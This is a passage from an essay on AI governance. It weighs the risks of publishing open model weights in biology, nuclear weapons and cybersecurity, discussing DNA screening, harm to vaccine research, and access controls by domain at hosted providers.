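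People can't be patched like software, which strengthens the case for keeping an expert virologist's abilities out of published weights. But an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory, so DNA screening can stop some attempts that a model's safeguards miss. Screening would do less against a state that can make its own DNA. Restrictions also do more harm to legitimate research in biology than in most subjects, because vaccine developers ask many of the same questions as attackers. How much of that harm is worth accepting depends on how much a model helps attackers. The trial by Hong and colleagues left that very uncertain for novices and didn't test experts.

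Nuclear weapons favour the attacker even more. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States spent heavily on missile defence during the Cold War without producing a reliable shield. But nuclear weapons are the weakest reason to restrict general-purpose models, because controls on nuclear material and specialised equipment still largely work whatever a model can explain.

A general-purpose model may have abilities in cybersecurity, virology and nuclear weapon design. A provider that hosts the model can open its cyber abilities to vetted defenders, restrict virology to approved scientists and block nuclear weapon design for everyone. A developer that publishes the weights makes a single decision for every subject and user. If it considers the model's cyber abilities safe to publish but its virology abilities too dangerous, it has to remove the latter first or withhold the whole model.
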